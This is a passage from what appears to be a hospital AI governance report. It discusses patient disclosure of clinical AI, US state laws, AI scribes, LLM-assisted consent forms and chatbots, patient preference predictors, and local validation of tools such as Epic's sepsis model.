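Hatherley's safety argument also doesn't cover tools that are safe enough to use but still risky enough to mention. Surgeons, for example, reduce the risk of a clot as far as they can and then tell the patient about the risk that remains. His warning that hospitals could use disclosure to escape blame is harder to answer. A committee should therefore reject any notice in which patients accept responsibility for the AI's errors, and should never relax a safety limit because patients have been warned.

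In a 2025 *JAMA* article, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, and her colleagues Char and Xu take a middle position. They caution that disclosing every tool would be impractical and could overwhelm patients and erode their trust, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*. In *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, Mello explains that whether to ask patients for permission, tell them or do neither depends on how great the risk of physical harm is, including how likely errors are to reach the patient. It also depends on whether patients can meaningfully respond, either by opting out or by changing their behaviour to protect their interests.

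Disclosure's effect on patients' behaviour matters most for the chart-summary tool. A patient who learns that software prepared the list of risks can mention that she had a clot in her leg after her last operation, even if she has no right to opt out.

A hospital could abuse both questions, though, by calling a tool low-risk because nobody has measured its errors, or by deciding that patients have no meaningful choice because it has chosen not to offer one. The committee should treat an unmeasured risk as serious and ask what choice the hospital could reasonably offer.

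### What disclosure does to satisfaction and trust

Hospitals may worry that patients will think less of their care if they know AI is used in it. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* by surveying a volunteer panel at Duke University's health system in late 2023. The panel was almost entirely current and former patients, and 1,455 of its 2,511 members responded.

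Each participant received three imaginary messages to a doctor, each with a reply. The messages were about a repeat prescription, a drug's side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Doctors wrote some of the replies, and GPT-3.5 wrote the others, which doctors lightly edited. The researchers also varied the label at random, so a reply might be attributed to AI, attributed to a human or left unlabelled, whoever had written it. Participants rated each reply on a five-point scale.

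They preferred the AI's replies, which tended to be longer and more detailed, rating them 0.30 points higher for satisfaction and 0.43 points higher for how cared for they felt. But whoever wrote the reply, an AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label and by 0.09 points compared with no label. The share of people satisfied was 78% for replies labelled as AI, 81% for unlabelled replies and 82% for replies labelled as human.

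Labelling a reply as AI-written therefore lowered its score only slightly. The label's effect didn't differ detectably between replies written by AI and those written by doctors, so an AI reply with an honest label would still score about 0.2 points higher than an unlabelled reply from a doctor. The effect also didn't vary detectably with the seriousness of the message, although the study may have been too small to show a difference.

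The results may not apply to every patient, because respondents were older and more likely to have a degree than the panel members who didn't reply, and none were waiting for a real scan result. The study also measured satisfaction rather than trust. In a 2024 *Nature Medicine* paper, Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde came closer to measuring trust by showing 2,280 people identical medical advice with different labels. Participants rated the advice as less reliable, and were less willing to follow it, if they believed that AI had been involved, even alongside a doctor. This harms patients if the advice is good, but some extra doubt could protect them from a confabulation.

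Cavalier and colleagues also asked participants to rank five ways of disclosing AI. The most popular, with 33% of first choices, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." Patients may like this wording best because it reveals the least. It is a poor model for hospitals because "automated tools" could mean a spellchecker, and the sentence is misleading if the AI wrote the draft and Dr. T. only approved it.

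### What the law requires

No single US federal law requires broad disclosure of AI in health care (Knutsson, *AI disclosure in healthcare*, January 2026). The duties come from the states, and states are adding more. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) counted more than 280 health AI bills introduced this year, and 33 of them had become law in 22 states by the summer. The table shows the main duties to patients.

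| State | In force | When it applies | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1 January 2025 | Generative AI produces a message to a patient about clinical matters, and no licensed professional reviews it | Say that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a person |
| Texas | 1 January 2026 | A provider uses AI in a health service or treatment | Give a written disclosure in plain language by the date of service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency |
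| Rhode Island | 22 June 2026 | AI documents a visit | Notify the patient and check the documentation for accuracy |
| Maine | 29 July 2026 | AI supports a therapist in a recorded or transcribed session | Explain the AI's purpose and the handling of the data in writing, and obtain consent |
| Louisiana | 1 August 2026 | AI records or documents a visit | Notify the patient |
| Colorado | 12 August 2026 | AI records or transcribes a therapy session | Explain the AI's purpose in writing and obtain written consent |

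California's rule, Assembly Bill 3030, exempts any message that a licensed professional has read and reviewed. Replies like those in the Duke study would need no label if a doctor approved each one, but replies a chatbot sends by itself would. The exemption gives hospitals a reason to keep a clinician involved, but it also covers a doctor who skims and approves forty drafts in ten minutes.

The Texas law is broader and less clear. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients*, it could affect virtually any AI system used in connection with care. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* describes a duty that applies when a patient "interacts with" an AI system, which may not cover the chart-summary tool because surgical patients never interact with it. A Texas hospital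 should disclose the tool anyway, since complying takes little effort. The law lets doctors give patients a link to a web page, though few patients are likely to follow it.

Colorado moved further towards general notice in May 2026, when it replaced its AI law with a narrower one. Manatt Health reports that organisations can now generally meet their duty to notify consumers with a prominent post on a website, and that the new law exempts most of what health care providers do.

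Most of these laws apply to AI output that patients can see or hear, such as a message or a recording, and contain little about AI that works in the background. Outside Texas, none of the rules in the table would cover the chart-summary tool, even though its errors could do more harm than a badly worded message about a repeat prescription.

### Recording the visit is a separate question

An AI scribe also raises the older question of whether a hospital may record a private conversation and pass it to a company. The hospital would need to answer this even if the scribe never made a mistake. US federal law generally allows a recording if one person in the conversation agrees, and that person can be the doctor. California and several other states require everyone in a confidential conversation to agree, including a relative who came with the patient.

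Patients have begun to sue over AI used without their knowledge. In November 2025, Jose Saucedo filed a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare, a health system in San Diego. He alleges that a clinic recorded his appointment with Abridge, an AI scribe, without telling him, and that his medical notes falsely say he consented. California law lets people claim $5,000 for each illegal recording, so a thousand recorded visits could cost a hospital $5 million.

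If Saucedo is right, his record contained false evidence of his consent. A hospital can guard against this by having staff, never the scribe or a template, enter each patient's answer.

Not all of the new state laws give patients a right to refuse AI. Senator Pamela Lauria, who sponsored Rhode Island's law on using AI to document visits, said in the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Law sponsored by Sen. Lauria, Rep. Tanzi requires disclosure of AI use* (2026) that patients would be able to opt out. But *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (Grady, LaMaster and Hopkins, 2026) lists only two requirements in the law, the notice and the accuracy check.

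Rhode Island's separate law on therapy does require written consent, but lawyers disagree about when. Manatt Health describes the requirement as applying to tools that simulate emotional attachment or companionship, while Grady and colleagues read it as also covering other AI support in recorded sessions. A therapist who uses an ordinary AI scribe would be wise to get written consent.

A hospital in any state should ask patients before recording them. Refusal is easy to honour because the doctor can write the note without a recording. Patients need to know who will keep the recording, for how long, and whether the company will train its models on it. They should also be able to stop the recording partway through, since someone who agreed to it for a sore knee may not want it to continue when she mentions that her husband hits her.

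### One rule for four uses

A committee could combine these arguments into a single rule, with state law as the minimum:

1. If the tool records the patient, or advises or treats her without a clinician's review, ask her permission and provide another way to get the care.
2. Otherwise, if the patient could help to prevent a serious error by knowing about the tool, tell her in time to do so.
3. Otherwise, give a general notice, and answer truthfully if she asks.

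The rule is based on Mello's questions about risk and the patient's ability to act. It also incorporates Hatherley's point that the hospital should fix some risks itself, since a warning doesn't protect a patient who can't act on it.

| Use | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recording scribe | Ask permission | It records the patient, and the doctor can write the note instead |
| Chart-summary tool | Tell the patient before the consent talk | She may remember a risk that the summary leaves out |
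| Image triage | General notice | A radiologist still reads every scan, and the patient can't tell whether the software ranked hers correctly |
| Chatbot that answers patients | Ask permission and label it throughout | No clinician reviews the answers, and staff could answer instead |

Image triage software moves scans that look urgent to the top of the radiologist's list. If it wrongly ranks a brain scan as routine, the patient may wait too long for treatment, so the general notice doesn't mean the risk is small. The hospital has to control that risk itself, for example by setting a maximum wait for every scan. Asking permission could also delay the scan of a patient with a suspected stroke. A Texas hospital would still have to give that patient a written disclosure, but could do so after the emergency.

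A patient can consent to a chatbot by choosing it over a nurse, provided she can reach the nurse. If the chatbot replies in three seconds but the nurse takes three days, the hospital has given her little choice. A chatbot that conducts the consent discussion would need much closer scrutiny.

For the chart-summary tool, the committee needs wording that a worried patient can understand. Mello recommends telling patients that the hospital uses an AI tool and explaining what it does, roughly how it works, what the clinician's role is, why the hospital believes the tool improves care, how the hospital monitors it, and what choice patients have, if any.

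The clinician's role probably deserves the most prominence in what patients are told. In *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems*, Nayan, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 6,514 posts from Reddit medical forums about the risks of health care AI. About 32% concerned human oversight and 30% safety, while fewer than 2% concerned personally identifiable information. Many people on those forums are clinicians or students, so the figures are only a rough guide to what patients want to know.

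The hospital could send this notice with the appointment letter, and the surgeon could repeat the request about past problems at the start of the consent talk:

> Your surgeon will use a computer program to help prepare for your appointment. The program uses artificial intelligence (AI) to summarise your medical record and list risks that may matter for your operation. Your surgeon checks the list against your record, and the two of you decide what to do. The program can make mistakes and leave things out. Please tell us if you have ever had a blood clot, serious bleeding or a bad reaction to an anaesthetic, even if you think we already know. We use the program because surgeons missed fewer risks with it in our own tests. Our staff check a sample of its summaries every month. If you have questions or concerns about the program, you can call the clinic or ask your surgeon.

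The hospital can claim that surgeons missed fewer risks only if they did so in its simulated clinic. A test that found no difference would meet the committee's condition for considering live use, but it would not support that claim. The request about past problems comes from the cheaper alternative that the dissenting committee member preferred, and it could catch some omissions even if the tool works badly.

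The notice doesn't offer an opt-out, because the clinic may not have time to honour one. If one patient in 20 refused the summary, surgeons would have to read ten more full records a day, taking over three hours at 20 minutes each. A surgeon can still agree to read the full record instead when a patient objects, and the clinic should count these objections. If they are rare, the hospital can add an opt-out to the notice.

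Patients who read only Portuguese need the notice in Portuguese, because they can't answer its request about past problems if they can't read it.

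## AI that helps to obtain consent or predicts a patient's wishes

The chart-summary tool only prepares the surgeon for the consent talk. Other systems take part in consent by writing the consent form or by explaining the operation to the patient and answering her questions. Researchers have also proposed systems that predict what a patient who can't decide for herself would choose. These systems need the strictest review because an unconscious patient can't object to a wrong prediction the way a conscious patient can question a form or a chatbot.

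### Consent forms that an LLM writes or simplifies

Many consent forms are too difficult for the patients who sign them. Guidance recommends a fourth- to sixth-grade reading level (ages 9 to 12, roughly), but forms from 104 US hospitals averaged an 11th-grade level, according to a study cited in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Readability and Quality*.

Researchers often calculate this level with the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

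grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The readability formula does not measure meaning. "One patient in ten gets a clot" and "One patient in two gets a clot" both score 0.6, so rewriting a form can make it much easier to read but also introduce false statements that the score does not detect.

In an early study, *Large Language Model−Based Chatbot vs Surgeon-Generated Informed Consent Documentation for Common Procedures* (2023), Decker, Trang and colleagues asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to explain the risks, benefits and alternatives of six operations. They compared its six texts with 30 that surgeons had written for real patients. Reviewers who didn't know which texts were ChatGPT's scored each part as complete (3), incomplete (2), absent (1) or incorrect (0).

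ChatGPT scored an average of 2.2 and the surgeons 1.6, mostly because ChatGPT did better on benefits and alternatives. Some surgeons had recorded only that they discussed these matters, which probably lowered their scores. On risks, both averaged 1.7, which is worse than "incomplete". ChatGPT had been told to write at a sixth-grade level, but its texts averaged grade 12.9. The surgeons' texts averaged 15.7, a difference that could be due to chance. The reviewers found errors in three of the surgeons' texts and none of ChatGPT's, but six texts are too few to establish that ChatGPT is accurate. Even if 39% of its texts contained an error, there would be about a one in 20 chance that six texts had none.

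Lifespan, Rhode Island's largest health system, has adopted a consent form simplified by an LLM. *Talk to Me* (Lui, 2024) describes how Fatima Mirza, a dermatology resident, and her colleagues told ChatGPT to convert consent forms to the average American reading level while preserving their content and meaning. Doctors, risk managers and malpractice lawyers were consulted on the results. *Using ChatGPT to Facilitate Truly Informed Medical Consent* (Rethinking Clinical Trials, 2024) reports that Lifespan adopted the simplified form for about 40,000 patients a year and that its reading level fell from grade 12.6 to 6.7.

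Members of the same team tested the method on consent forms from 15 hospitals. *Bridging the literacy gap for surgical consents* (Ali, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median reading level fell from grade 13.9 to 8.9. Three doctors and a malpractice defence lawyer agreed that nothing important in the content had changed, but all four had co-written the paper. The forms were also generic and named no operation, so they contained few medical facts that the model could get wrong.

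Later studies used forms with more medical detail, and the results were less reassuring. *Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o's simplified versions of liver surgery forms from seven Korean hospitals. The simplified forms were about 30% shorter and easier to read, but specialists who didn't know which version they were reading rated their risk descriptions at 1.92, compared with 2.29 for the originals, on a scale adapted from Decker's. The difference was statistically significant only after the researchers allowed for differences between hospitals and raters. The model generally kept the list of complications but often cut details about how severe they could be and how doctors would manage them.

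*Quality, readability, and information fidelity* compared 70 pairs of consent texts for targeted therapies, drugs used mainly against cancer. Reviewers found invented content in 27% of the LLM's texts and none of the doctors'. More of the doctors' texts left something out (20%, compared with 9% of the LLM's), though that difference could be due to chance. A hospital can catch many omissions with a checklist, but someone has to check every statement against a source to catch invented content.

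How complete an AI-written consent letter appears depends on the checklist used to score it. *Large language models and artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, describes a 2024 test by Roberts and colleagues on consent letters for cosmetic surgery. GPT-4's letters covered 99% of the complications listed on a professional society's website but only 52% of those in the society's consent documents. ChatGPT also described every complication as "rare", including the common ones.

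None of these studies tested patients. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a 2026 review, reports that none of the consent-document studies it covers showed better comprehension, better decisions or safer care. Ali and colleagues cite estimates that between 1% and 45% of patients read the consent form.

### The argument for Consent-GPT

Unlike a consent form, a chatbot can answer a patient's questions. *Consent-GPT* (Allen, Earp and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical app that a patient uses in the weeks before an operation to block her fallopian tubes. She has already discussed contraception with her doctor and chosen the operation in principle. The app explains the procedure and answers her questions, then sends a transcript to her, her doctor and her medical record. On the day of the operation, the doctor briefly confirms the information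 and her consent.

Allen and colleagues compare the app with current practice, in which surgeons often delegate this second conversation to junior doctors, sometimes on the morning of the operation. In one survey of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology, nearly 90% had sought consent without knowing enough about the risks. In another, 73% of Irish surgical interns had never been supervised while seeking consent. They argue that if surgeons may delegate the conversation to junior doctors, they may also delegate it to an LLM under the same conditions, and that the LLM would probably do it better. If evidence confirmed this, doctors might have a duty to prefer the LLM.

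The weak point of this argument is its premise that the current delegation is acceptable. If nine in ten trainees have sought consent without knowing the risks, the hospital should train them or stop delegating to them, and a chatbot that does better may still not be good enough. Some courts don't accept delegation at all. In *Shinal v. Toms* (2017), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a neurosurgeon had not obtained valid consent because he left part of the explanation to an assistant. Courts that take this view are unlikely to let a surgeon leave the explanation to a chatbot.

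### Objections to consent chatbots

Responsibility is the most obvious difficulty. Under the UK's professional guidance, a doctor who seeks consent for a colleague must recognise when a question is beyond her and refer it back. Allen and colleagues concede that an LLM can't assess its own abilities in this way or take responsibility for its answers. They argue that the treating doctor stays responsible and must review the LLM's messages to the patient. This settles who is to blame, but the doctor may save no time if she reads two weeks of messages properly, and may miss a wrong answer if she skims them.

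A chatbot could also steer a patient towards the operation. In a sample conversation that Allen and colleagues generated, Jane says that the operation sounds risky but that she doesn't want to upset her partner. The chatbot tells her that the decision is hers and suggests talking to her partner and perhaps to her doctor or a counsellor, which leaves it to Jane to raise the problem. A careful junior doctor would tell the surgeon at once, because Jane's partner may be pressuring her into permanent sterilisation.

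Hospitals can test whether a chatbot steers patients by changing only the values that the patient states in a case. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) gave four LLMs clinical cases with 13 different endings. One ending stated no preference, and the other 12 were pairs of opposing views on six subjects, such as risk and length of life. The models made a recommendation for each case and rated how aggressive it was. If a chatbot promotes surgery equally to a patient who fears complications and one who doesn't, it isn't responding to what either patient values.

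False reassurance is harder to notice because patients may like it. The chatbot's first explanation to Jane didn't mention pain. When she complained, it apologised "if you feel" that the information was incomplete and described the pain as similar to that of most operations. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 33 studies, describes one in which LLM-written leaflets about painkillers were more positive in tone than the standard leaflets. That tone may calm a patient who has good reason to hesitate.

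A patient can tap "I understand" without understanding what she has been told. Allen and colleagues suggest simpler answers and built-in questions to check that she is paying attention. Those would help, but she could answer a question about infection rates correctly without realising that she won't be able to drive for weeks. A clinician can find such gaps by asking her to explain in her own words what will happen and what could go wrong, a method called teach-back.

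*Empowering Patient Autonomy* (Allen, Levy and Wilkinson, 2025) draws on a view of autonomy in which people always make decisions with outside support, such as advice, maps and calculators. If the support is reliable, this is a good reply to those who might object that a patient who relies on AI isn't really deciding for herself. Unreliable AI could make a patient less able to get what she chose, just as a wrong map makes a traveller less able to reach her destination.

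The public is less comfortable with the idea than these replies might suggest. Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, showed 376 UK adults the same consent conversation and told them it was with a surgeon, a junior doctor or an AI app. About 86% strongly agreed that consent was valid when the surgeon obtained it, 89% when the junior doctor did and 63% when the app did. While 97% would have been satisfied with the surgeon, 60% would have been satisfied with the app. But people's opinion of a consent process is weak evidence of its quality, since they may approve of a conversation that left out an important risk.

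### What patients understood

Dababneh and colleagues describe three randomised trials in which patients used ChatGPT as part of consent. Only one, run in Turkey by Aydin and colleagues (2023), measured what patients themselves understood. It let patients ask GPT-3 about coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. They understood the risks better than patients whom a doctor had informed in the usual way, and the two groups were about equally satisfied.

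In Canada, Chung and colleagues (2024) had men use GPT-4 before a vasectomy consultation. Clinicians rated these men's understanding at 8.8, compared with 6.7 for men who hadn't used it, and their consultations were about three minutes shorter. However, the men didn't take a test of their understanding, and clinicians may have rated them higher simply because it was easier to talk to someone who arrived with questions.

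Gan and colleagues (2025) measured anxiety and satisfaction among knee replacement patients in China. Those who used ChatGPT were less anxious and more satisfied, but this doesn't establish that they understood the risks of surgery, because a patient who had overlooked the risk of a blood clot might also be less anxious and more satisfied.

All three trials had some risk of bias, partly because patients and staff knew who was using the AI. The trials support letting patients ask a chatbot questions before they see a clinician, but not replacing the clinician.

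A patient is also more likely to receive a wrong answer in a longer conversation. In another study in the review, spinal surgeons judged that 1.3% of ChatGPT's answers contained serious medical errors. If errors were independent, a patient who asked ten questions would have about a one in eight chance of receiving at least one such answer. Newer models probably make fewer serious errors, but the hospital should measure the error rate per conversation as well as per answer.

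### Predicting what a patient would choose

When a patient can't decide, doctors look for an advance directive, a written record of her wishes. Most people never write one, and a directive often fails to cover the situation that arises, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a 2025 review of the arguments. A surrogate, usually a relative, then has to make the decision the patient would have made, which ethicists call substituted judgment.

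*Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review in which surrogates misjudged the patient's choice about a third of the time. Estranged relatives and court-appointed surrogates often do no better than chance, according to *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*. Many surrogates also find the responsibility agonising.

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, values and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in various imaginary situations. A statistical model would then use similar people's answers to estimate how likely an incapacitated patient was to want a treatment. Rid and Wendler argued that, for an average person, the predictor could be at least as accurate as surrogates.

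A predictor can be more accurate than surrogates on average and still be wrong about every patient whose wishes differ from the majority's. Suppose 70 of 100 similar patients would refuse long-term ventilation. A predictor that always follows the majority is right about those 70, slightly better than surrogates who are right two-thirds of the time. But it is wrong about all 30 who would want the ventilator, and they may die as a result, even though a daughter might know that her mother was one of them.

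Critics also object that a prediction from other people's answers doesn't respect the patient as an individual, even when it is correct. Her age and religion may correlate with refusing a ventilator without being her reasons for refusing one. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded by proposing a personalised predictor, P4, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. Developers would further train an LLM on material about the patient, such as her writing and past treatment choices, so that its prediction reflected her own values.

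P4 improves on the first proposal because it could in principle identify the 30 patients, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A daughter can say, "Mum told me after Dad's stroke that she would hate to depend on a machine", and a doctor can ask what her mother meant. An LLM can produce an equally convincing sentence that the patient never said or thought. A surrogate's judgment is also only a prediction, but other people can question its basis.

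*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* also rejects P4, and its title may be right. A relative can read whatever the patient wrote about ventilators in her emails, and if she wrote nothing about them, the model has to infer her wishes from what she wrote about other things. The best defence of P4 is that it could combine many small clues that no relative has time to read, but somebody would have to show that this works.

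Training data can also make the effects of unfair treatment look like patients' preferences. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. A model could predict that these patients want more aggressive treatment, when some of them were trying to make sure that doctors didn't give up on them too soon.

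Recent work has done more to refine the arguments than to test a predictor. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), P4's proposers answer their critics but still describe it as not yet realised. The 2026 test of four LLMs is relevant, but the models had an easier task because they were told what the patient valued, which a predictor has to work out. A proper test would recruit people who can still make their own decisions, ask what treatment they would want, hide their answers, and compare how accurately the predictor and their relatives guess them. It would also report separately how often each would have wrongly withheld treatment and how often each would have wrongly given it. Hospitals shouldn't use a predictor to make decisions about patients until it passes such a test.

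### What a reviewer should require

Four requirements apply to all three uses, though they take a different form in each.

| Requirement | Consent form | Consent chatbot | Preference predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named clinician who confirms understanding | Asks the patient to explain the operation and its main risks | Does the same, reads the transcript first, and checks that nobody is pressuring her | Confirms that the patient can't decide and that the surrogate knows the prediction may be wrong |
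| A fixed source text | A dated, approved document supplies every medical fact and figure | The chatbot takes facts only from that document and refers other questions to staff | The patient's directive overrides any prediction, and the software shows her own words with their dates |
| A record of what was said | The exact version that the patient signed | The full transcript and the model version | The prediction, the data behind it, and the surrogate's view before and after seeing it |
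| Limits on persuasion | Gives numbers for harms and benefits alike, and never just "rare" | Doesn't urge the patient to agree, and passes any doubts to the surgeon | Shows the surrogate a probability, only after she has given her own view, and makes no recommendation |

Mirza took a similar position on the source text in a 2024 talk, summarised by Rethinking Clinical Trials. She said the field wasn't ready for chatbots that personalise consent and that hospitals should use central documents for now.

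### How a false complication rate reaches a patient

Suppose an update makes the chart-summary tool print a complication rate beside each risk. For a patient awaiting a knee replacement, it prints "blood clot in the lung: about 1 in 1,000". The model made this figure up, and the hospital's approved information sheet gives 1 in 100 (both numbers are invented for this example). The patient had planned to try physiotherapy first if the risk was above 1 in 200. The surgeon reads her the tool's figure, so she signs the consent form.

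The clinician's check on understanding would not have caught the false figure, because the patient would accurately repeat "one in a thousand" when the surgeon asked her to explain the risk. Limits on persuasion would not have helped either, because the sentence is neutral and gives a number. The record would let the hospital find other patients who heard the false figure, but only after someone had noticed the error.

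The fixed source text would have stopped it if the hospital had enforced that text with ordinary software. The LLM may choose which risks to list, but a separate program inserts each rate from the approved sheet and blocks any rate that isn't on the sheet. Telling the model to use the sheet is less reliable, because it can still generate a different number.

The approved figure of one in 100 is an average, so it may still be wrong for this patient. Her risk is higher if she has had a clot before, and the sheet should include this. If she has had one, the surgeon should give her an estimate that accounts for it or tell her plainly that there is no reliable estimate for someone like her.

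## Testing a system before it affects patients

The governance committee allowed a silent trial of the chart-summary tool because nobody had measured how often its summaries of this hospital's records omit a serious risk. A silent trial is one of four stages in which a hospital can gather evidence about a system. The system's output influences care only in the last stage.

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it can't show |
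|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor evidence | The maker reports tests on other hospitals' patients | Whether the system can work somewhere | Whether it works here |
| Retrospective local validation | The hospital runs the system on its own past records | Accuracy on local patients, including those with rare problems | Whether live data arrive complete and in time |
| Silent trial | The system runs on live data, but clinicians don't see the output | Whether the accuracy holds up in daily operation | How clinicians respond, and so whether patients benefit |
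| Limited launch | A few clinicians use the output under close supervision | Workload, misuse and effects on decisions | Rare harms or, without a comparison group, any benefit |

A hospital should be willing to stop testing a tool after any stage. If the tool fails on last year's records, a silent trial would only waste clinicians' time.

Vendor evidence is often limited, even for FDA-authorised products. Researchers could link only 2.5% of 1,357 authorised AI devices to registered prospective trials, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026). They found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for three of the devices.

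Independent tests can find a tool less accurate than its vendor reported. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a meta-analysis of 22 independent studies of prediction tools from Epic, whose health record software had 42% of the US acute care market in 2024. The tools' average accuracy was consistently lower than Epic had reported. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models.

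When a hospital tests a system on past records, it has to hide anything that nobody knew at the time. Suppose it tests the chart-summary tool on patients who had operations last year. If the tool can read letters written after the operation, it may find a mention of a blood clot that the surgeon could not have read about beforehand. The tool would then perform better in the test than it would in the clinic.

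### Why exam scores don't predict performance on local records

LLM vendors often quote scores on medical exams. Griot and colleagues explain that researchers have relied on multiple-choice questions for medical students largely because these are available, easy to administer and reproducible. But in a hospital, the software first has to find the relevant facts, which an exam question supplies in one paragraph.

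The assistant at Saint-Luc in Brussels shows how much depends on which documents the LLM receives. It gives the LLM up to 20 of the hospital's own documents, within a limit of 50,000 characters. It also selects the ten most recent discharge letters, consultation notes and imaging reports from other hospitals and clinics. If only the eleventh most recent mentions a patient's clot, the LLM won't receive that fact, even if it could answer every exam question about clots correctly.

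Broader benchmarks cover tasks closer to clinical work, including writing notes and messages to patients. Griot and colleagues point out that these benchmarks don't measure the effect on clinicians' work. A hospital can use a benchmark to rule out weak models, but it needs evidence from its own records before approving one.

### How prevalence affects a predictive model

For a predictive model, the local test should include positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct. As the two wards with the same sepsis score showed, it depends on prevalence, the share of all patients who have the condition:

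PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

That score had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. At a prevalence of 5%, it would flag 40 of the 50 patients with sepsis in every 1,000 and 95 of the 950 without it. About 30% of its alerts would therefore be correct. On the second ward, where the prevalence was 2%, only 14% were correct. To reach 30% there, the score would need a specificity of about 96%. The hospital might achieve this by raising the alert threshold, but the score would then miss more patients with sepsis.

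The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes, but they often don't. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's sepsis model at four US health systems, setting the threshold at each to catch 60% of sepsis cases. At the University of Michigan, 4.1% of the visits and stays they analysed involved sepsis, as did 13% of those the model flagged. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, only 1.8% involved sepsis, but 20% of those flagged did.

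The difference came from specificity, which was 83% at Michigan and 96% at MetroHealth. Michigan's patients probably had more complex illnesses, which can make sepsis harder to tell apart from their other problems. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a similar pattern at nine hospitals that used the model's first version. A hospital therefore has to measure sensitivity, specificity and prevalence in its own patients before using the formula, rather than take the first two from the vendor.

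### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and their colleagues at Michigan published a test of it on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), but only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The flagged patients included only 183 with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, the group an alert could have helped most.

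The model's area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it scores a patient with sepsis higher than one without, was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributed the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis and dated its onset from the clinician's response, such as an order for antibiotics. A model could therefore do well by "predicting" sepsis that a doctor had already recognised.

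Later tests supported this explanation. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the first version's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when researchers counted only scores from before treatment. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the model in two county emergency departments. Within a six-hour window, the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

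Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital trains on its own patients. It performed better than the first across 227,091 visits and stays at the four health systems, where Wong and colleagues measured AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, up from 0.65 to 0.84. But the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

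Michigan also had a problem that no threshold could fix. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, and 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases met the definition during that time.

As of August 2025, 95 organisations used the second version, but more than 100 still used the first. Neither study of the second version measured whether it saves lives. Dutta and colleagues cite one hospital study in which the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44% after staff began receiving alerts from the first version. They warn that staff may have started to diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alerts saved nobody.

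### What a silent trial adds

Dutta and colleagues tested the second version silently in 2024 at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. The model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, but clinicians didn't see the scores. Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of the 198,494 visits and stays, and a threshold of 9 out of 100 caught 82.4% of those cases. For every 1,000 patients, this means about 212 alerts, 24 of them correct, and five missed cases.

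Keeping the scores hidden also prevents the alerts from influencing the diagnosis they are meant to predict. At the four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues, clinicians received the alerts. An alert could prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study defined sepsis partly by those orders, so some alerts may have counted as correct partly because of the orders they prompted. The effect was probably small, because sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the new version was introduced.

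Dutta and colleagues could not learn whether nurses would act on 212 alerts. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023.

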